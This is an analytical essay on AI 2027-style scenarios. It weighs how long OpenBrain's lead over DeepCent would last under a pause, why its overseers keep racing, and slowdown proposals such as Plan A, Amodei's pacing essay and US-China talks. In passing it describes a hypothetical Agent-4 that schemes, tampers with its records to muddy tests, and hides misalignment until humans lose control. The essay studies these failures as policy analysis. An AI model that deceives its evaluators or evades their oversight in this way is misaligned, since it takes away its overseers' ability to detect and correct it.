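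At the other extreme, DeepCent's multiplier might stay at 10. OpenBrain did about 2.7 years' worth of research between June and August, so DeepCent, now two months behind, would need 100 days rather than 60 to reach OpenBrain's August position. If OpenBrain halted for 14 days, DeepCent would do 140 days' worth of research in that time. Once OpenBrain resumed at a multiplier of 25, it would gain 15 days of research on DeepCent every day and restore its earlier lead in just over nine days.

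A pause would shrink OpenBrain's lead even less if the rival depends on copying. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argued that Chinese AI progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the US would slow China too. If half of DeepCent's progress came from copying OpenBrain, a long halt would shrink OpenBrain's lead only about half as much as it would without copying. The difference would be smaller for a short halt, because DeepCent would still have two months' worth of OpenBrain's discoveries to copy.

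The two-month lead also limits what OpenBrain can achieve by stopping alone. Even if OpenBrain stopped for good, DeepCent could have its own version of Agent-4 two months later, probably with similar flaws. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent suspects its model is misaligned but keeps going for fear of falling further behind. Stopping alone therefore helps only if it leads to something else, such as a safer system or an agreement with China.

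### How long the lead lasts in the slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain restricts Agent-4 in October and has lost its two-month lead by December, roughly as simple arithmetic predicts.

Two months is not long enough for the detour, which takes about three because OpenBrain has no aligned system as capable as October's Agent-4 until Safer-2 in January. OpenBrain avoids falling far behind partly because American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by about 25 per cent, so DeepCent needs 2.7 months to make two months' progress.

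OpenBrain regains its lead because the President pools American computing power in November, which raises the company's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 per cent to 50, five times DeepCent's. By February 2028 OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. DeepCent's multiplier has risen from 10 to 150 in six months, and at the same exponential rate would reach 200 in about 19 days. By this rough measure, OpenBrain is less than three weeks ahead despite having five times the computing power, which helps to explain why its researchers cannot get more time to check Safer-4 in April.

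The government can hardly pool computing power again, because the rest of America's is too scattered or too hard to secure. Pooling also puts the most powerful AIs under a small group of executives and officials, a few of whom fantasise about taking over the world. It frightens China too, which considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. The White House had drawn up the pooling plan in August, so it could have acted before the pause instead of waiting until DeepCent was catching up.

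### Did the overseers lack time or a reason to stop?

In the race ending, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, and the humans eventually lose control. They arguably don't have enough time. OpenBrain can expose Agent-4 within a month, but it needs about three months to replace it with a safe model that is equally capable, and its lead over DeepCent is only two months. Members who fear DeepCent could reasonably conclude that any pause long enough to solve the problem would lose the race.

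Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a few months would probably not be enough for alignment, because developers would have to halt and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and might have to restart some training runs with a different design. They also couldn't rely on fixing each failure after it happened, as OpenAI could after the Hugging Face breach, because a misaligned AI that understood its situation might hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to.

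The case for blaming incentives rests on what the American government does as its lead changes:

| Date and ending | American lead | What China does | What the US does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2027, both endings | 2 months | Proposes talks on arms control | Does not take them up |
| November 2027, race | 3 months | Offers major concessions for a pause | Refuses because it is winning |
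| December 2027, slowdown | None | Wants a mutual slowdown | Considers several deals and does nothing |
| February 2028, slowdown | About 19 days, by the estimate above | Hints at war if the US races ahead | Races |

In November, the US is furthest ahead and China is offering to stop too, but the extra month of lead gives the US another reason to continue. This suggests that a short lead isn't the main obstacle to stopping. In December, neither side has a lead to protect, and the AI Futures Project describes the main problem as political. Neither government wants to be seen giving in, and neither trusts the technology for checking that the other has stopped.

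The committee has the same lead and the same evidence in both endings, but it votes opposite ways. This also counts against a shortage of time as the explanation for its decisions.

Some people who warn of a race also profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell to the Pentagon, used the threat from China to argue for more military spending on AI. In the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI received one worth $249 million. Their warnings could still be right, but a committee should ask for independent evidence of how close the rival is. OpenBrain's executives have a similar interest in the committee's decision.

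Incentives explain the overseers' choices better than a lack of time does. Time is short, but this mostly affects what OpenBrain can achieve after it stops. A longer lead over the rival would help a committee that already wanted to pause, but the committee in the race ending would probably use it to keep racing.

The incentive to race also depends on OpenBrain controlling its own AI. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, officials recognise that if they race ahead with a misaligned system, neither country wins and "the AI would win". In the earlier example of an imperfect test, a single positive result raised the chance that Agent-4 was scheming to 43 per cent. A committee that accepted this figure would see that finishing first offered only slightly better than even odds of winning.

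### A lead of one month

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, the later scenario, gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. DeepCent starts more than six months behind and catches up by stealing American models. By simple arithmetic, a two-week halt would erase almost half of OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals.

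The government still has time to spend a week testing Agent-4 against Elaris's model, Elara-3. The results look ambiguous to human scientists, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its records. The White House nevertheless decides it can't keep running a system that is "more likely than not to be misaligned", and shuts Agent-4 down.

The decision to shut down Agent-4 is easier because OpenBrain's lead matters less to the government than to OpenBrain. The shutdown could ruin the company's position, but the country still has Elara-3, which is only about a month behind. If the US still had a six-month lead over DeepCent, it could easily absorb that delay. The US falls behind in November because DeepCent has secretly learned from a stolen copy of Agent-4. The President then transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, and the US narrowly regains the lead in December.

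A close race makes each company more reluctant to slow down. NeuroMorph raises safety's share of its computing power from 4 per cent to 9, but because OpenBrain is pulling ahead, it doesn't stop to check whether its newest model is hiding its misalignment. This pressure nevertheless plays little part in the scenario's explanation of how events differ from AI 2027. In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses only 3 per cent of its computing power for alignment despite having a longer lead.

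Competition also helps the overseers in some ways. The companies release powerful models sooner, so the public and government learn about the dangers earlier, and it is more likely that at least one company has an aligned system. At the end of the year, the US signs a treaty with China and several other countries. These countries shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power at first, and they ban AI research until late 2028, which gives governments most of a year in which AI hardly advances.

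Kokotajlo finds these events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he says similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. He thinks the US might have kept racing, or the crisis might have ended in a world war.

### Plan A

If every developer slows down equally, none of them loses its lead. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026, proposes such an agreement, called Plan A. Unlike AI 2027, it is a recommendation. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The proposal is for a "verified slowdown" that would eventually include all major powers, according to Axios' *First look*.

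Kokotajlo described four principles to Rodriguez and Cox. Countries would avoid intelligence explosions, and companies would publish how they train their models and what they do in their research clusters. Other companies and countries would be able to catch up, so that no small group controlled the most powerful AI. Each country would regulate its own companies, and other countries would be able to check.

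The fourth principle is that countries should be able to undo what they build during the slowdown. They will keep adding chips, so if the deal collapsed after several years, companies might restart the race with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. Research would then go faster than if the countries had never paused, and overseers would have even less time. Kokotajlo therefore wants governments to destroy any datacentres built after the deal if it breaks down.

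Detecting cheating looks feasible in theory. According to the interview's summary, about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in datacentres large enough for countries to declare, and monitoring equipment would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new datacentre. AI 2027 estimates that a hidden project with 5 per cent of a country's computing power would do research at about 5 per cent of the speed. At that rate, it would need more than three years to make two months' progress.

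Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast assumed that research depends less on computing power. By that formula, the hidden project would run at about 30 per cent of full speed and need less than seven months. The formula was for human researchers, who don't need chips to think, so 30 per cent is probably too high for a project staffed by AIs. But if the true speed was anywhere near that, inspectors would have to find hidden datacentres much sooner than the 5 per cent figure suggests.

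Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls the joint regulatory regime with China the plan's "linchpin". But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the two countries would struggle to agree on terms even if they could verify them. China would want access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. If the US kept a decisive advantage, China would see the deal as containment.

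The story in AI 2027 supports Friedman's objection, since China wants a pause when it is behind and the US refuses when it is ahead. Kokotajlo answers that Americans should also want protection from their own AIs, and from leaders who might use those AIs to take power. He contrasts AIs with nuclear weapons, which are very unlikely to turn on the country that owns them. His answer will persuade only people who think these dangers are serious.

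Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One possible rule would make companies use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research. He and his colleagues put the chance of Plan A or something similar at 5 to 20 per cent. He thinks there would be roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it happened.

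### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei's public position changed during 2026. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz read Amodei's January essay as a commitment to keep racing because others would go ahead regardless. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. By 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei was calling for a slower pace.

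That essay proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Slowing frontier AI development this way might give society an extra year or two. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who could give overseers better evidence but would not slow research by themselves.

An extra year sounds long compared with OpenBrain's two-month lead, but its value depends on how much research still has to fit into the time available. Between the superhuman coder and superintelligence, AI 2027 compresses 118 years of human research into about one. If all the extra time fell in this period and research proceeded evenly, a danger four years of research away would arrive after the following times:

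| Proposal | Time from superhuman coder to superintelligence | Time until the danger arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No slowdown | 1 year | 12 days |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | 2 to 3 years | 25 to 37 days |
| Plan A | About 11 years | About 4½ months |

A committee that needs a month to decide would be too late without a slowdown. With Amodei's slowdown, it would be either slightly late or just in time, and under Plan A it would have several months to spare.

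Research would not proceed evenly, and companies could add the extra time when it helps most. Plan A includes a pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches top human experts, and countries could extend it indefinitely if they hadn't solved alignment. An extra year would likewise be far more useful just before the first dangerous system than spread over the whole period, but somebody would have to recognise that point before research passed it.

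The law Amodei proposed in November would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successor. If all American companies followed it, none would fall behind another by waiting. The law would give overseers two or three months to examine Agent-4, but OpenBrain leads DeepCent by only 60 days. DeepCent could catch up during the wait unless China adopted a similar rule or older models kept OpenBrain's research going.

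### Talks between the US and China

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The US also announced a regular dialogue on superintelligence, which China described in its statement as simply an AI dialogue.

The dialogue would not slow research, so it would not by itself give anyone more time to decide, but it could reduce how long a decision takes. If a government found signs of a dangerous AI and needed three weeks to arrange talks, a working channel might save most of that time. At a research speed multiplier of 50, three weeks of research equals almost three years at the normal pace.

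Regular meetings would be too slow on their own. Tsinghua University's CISS, a security research centre, has held unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019. The 14 rounds so far, about two a year, have produced three reports on terminology. Agreeing on terms is useful preparation, but at its September speed, OpenBrain would do 25 years of research between rounds.

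Kokotajlo models cooperation on the wartime alliance between the US and the Soviet Union, which had been hostile before it and spied on each other throughout. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, working out what to do as events unfold. When an AI did something alarming, they would already know whom to call and could start deliberating the same day.

### Opposition to a slowdown

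Trump rejected slowing down. CBS News reported that he had said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported that he vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI. Earlier that month he had argued that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The President in AI 2027 also has the advantage of being one person, who can decide faster than a committee, and he uses his authority to keep OpenBrain running.

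Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. If companies can be trusted to stop when they find a problem, a common rule would hold back careful developers for no reason.

His example shows that a company will sometimes accept a delay, but it is less reassuring about a case like Agent-4, where the company would have to give up its best researcher as well as a product launch. A company with a one-month lead would lose almost half of it by stopping for two weeks, and it would have to stop again after each new warning. If it knew its competitors had to stop too, it would not have to weigh its lead against the warning.
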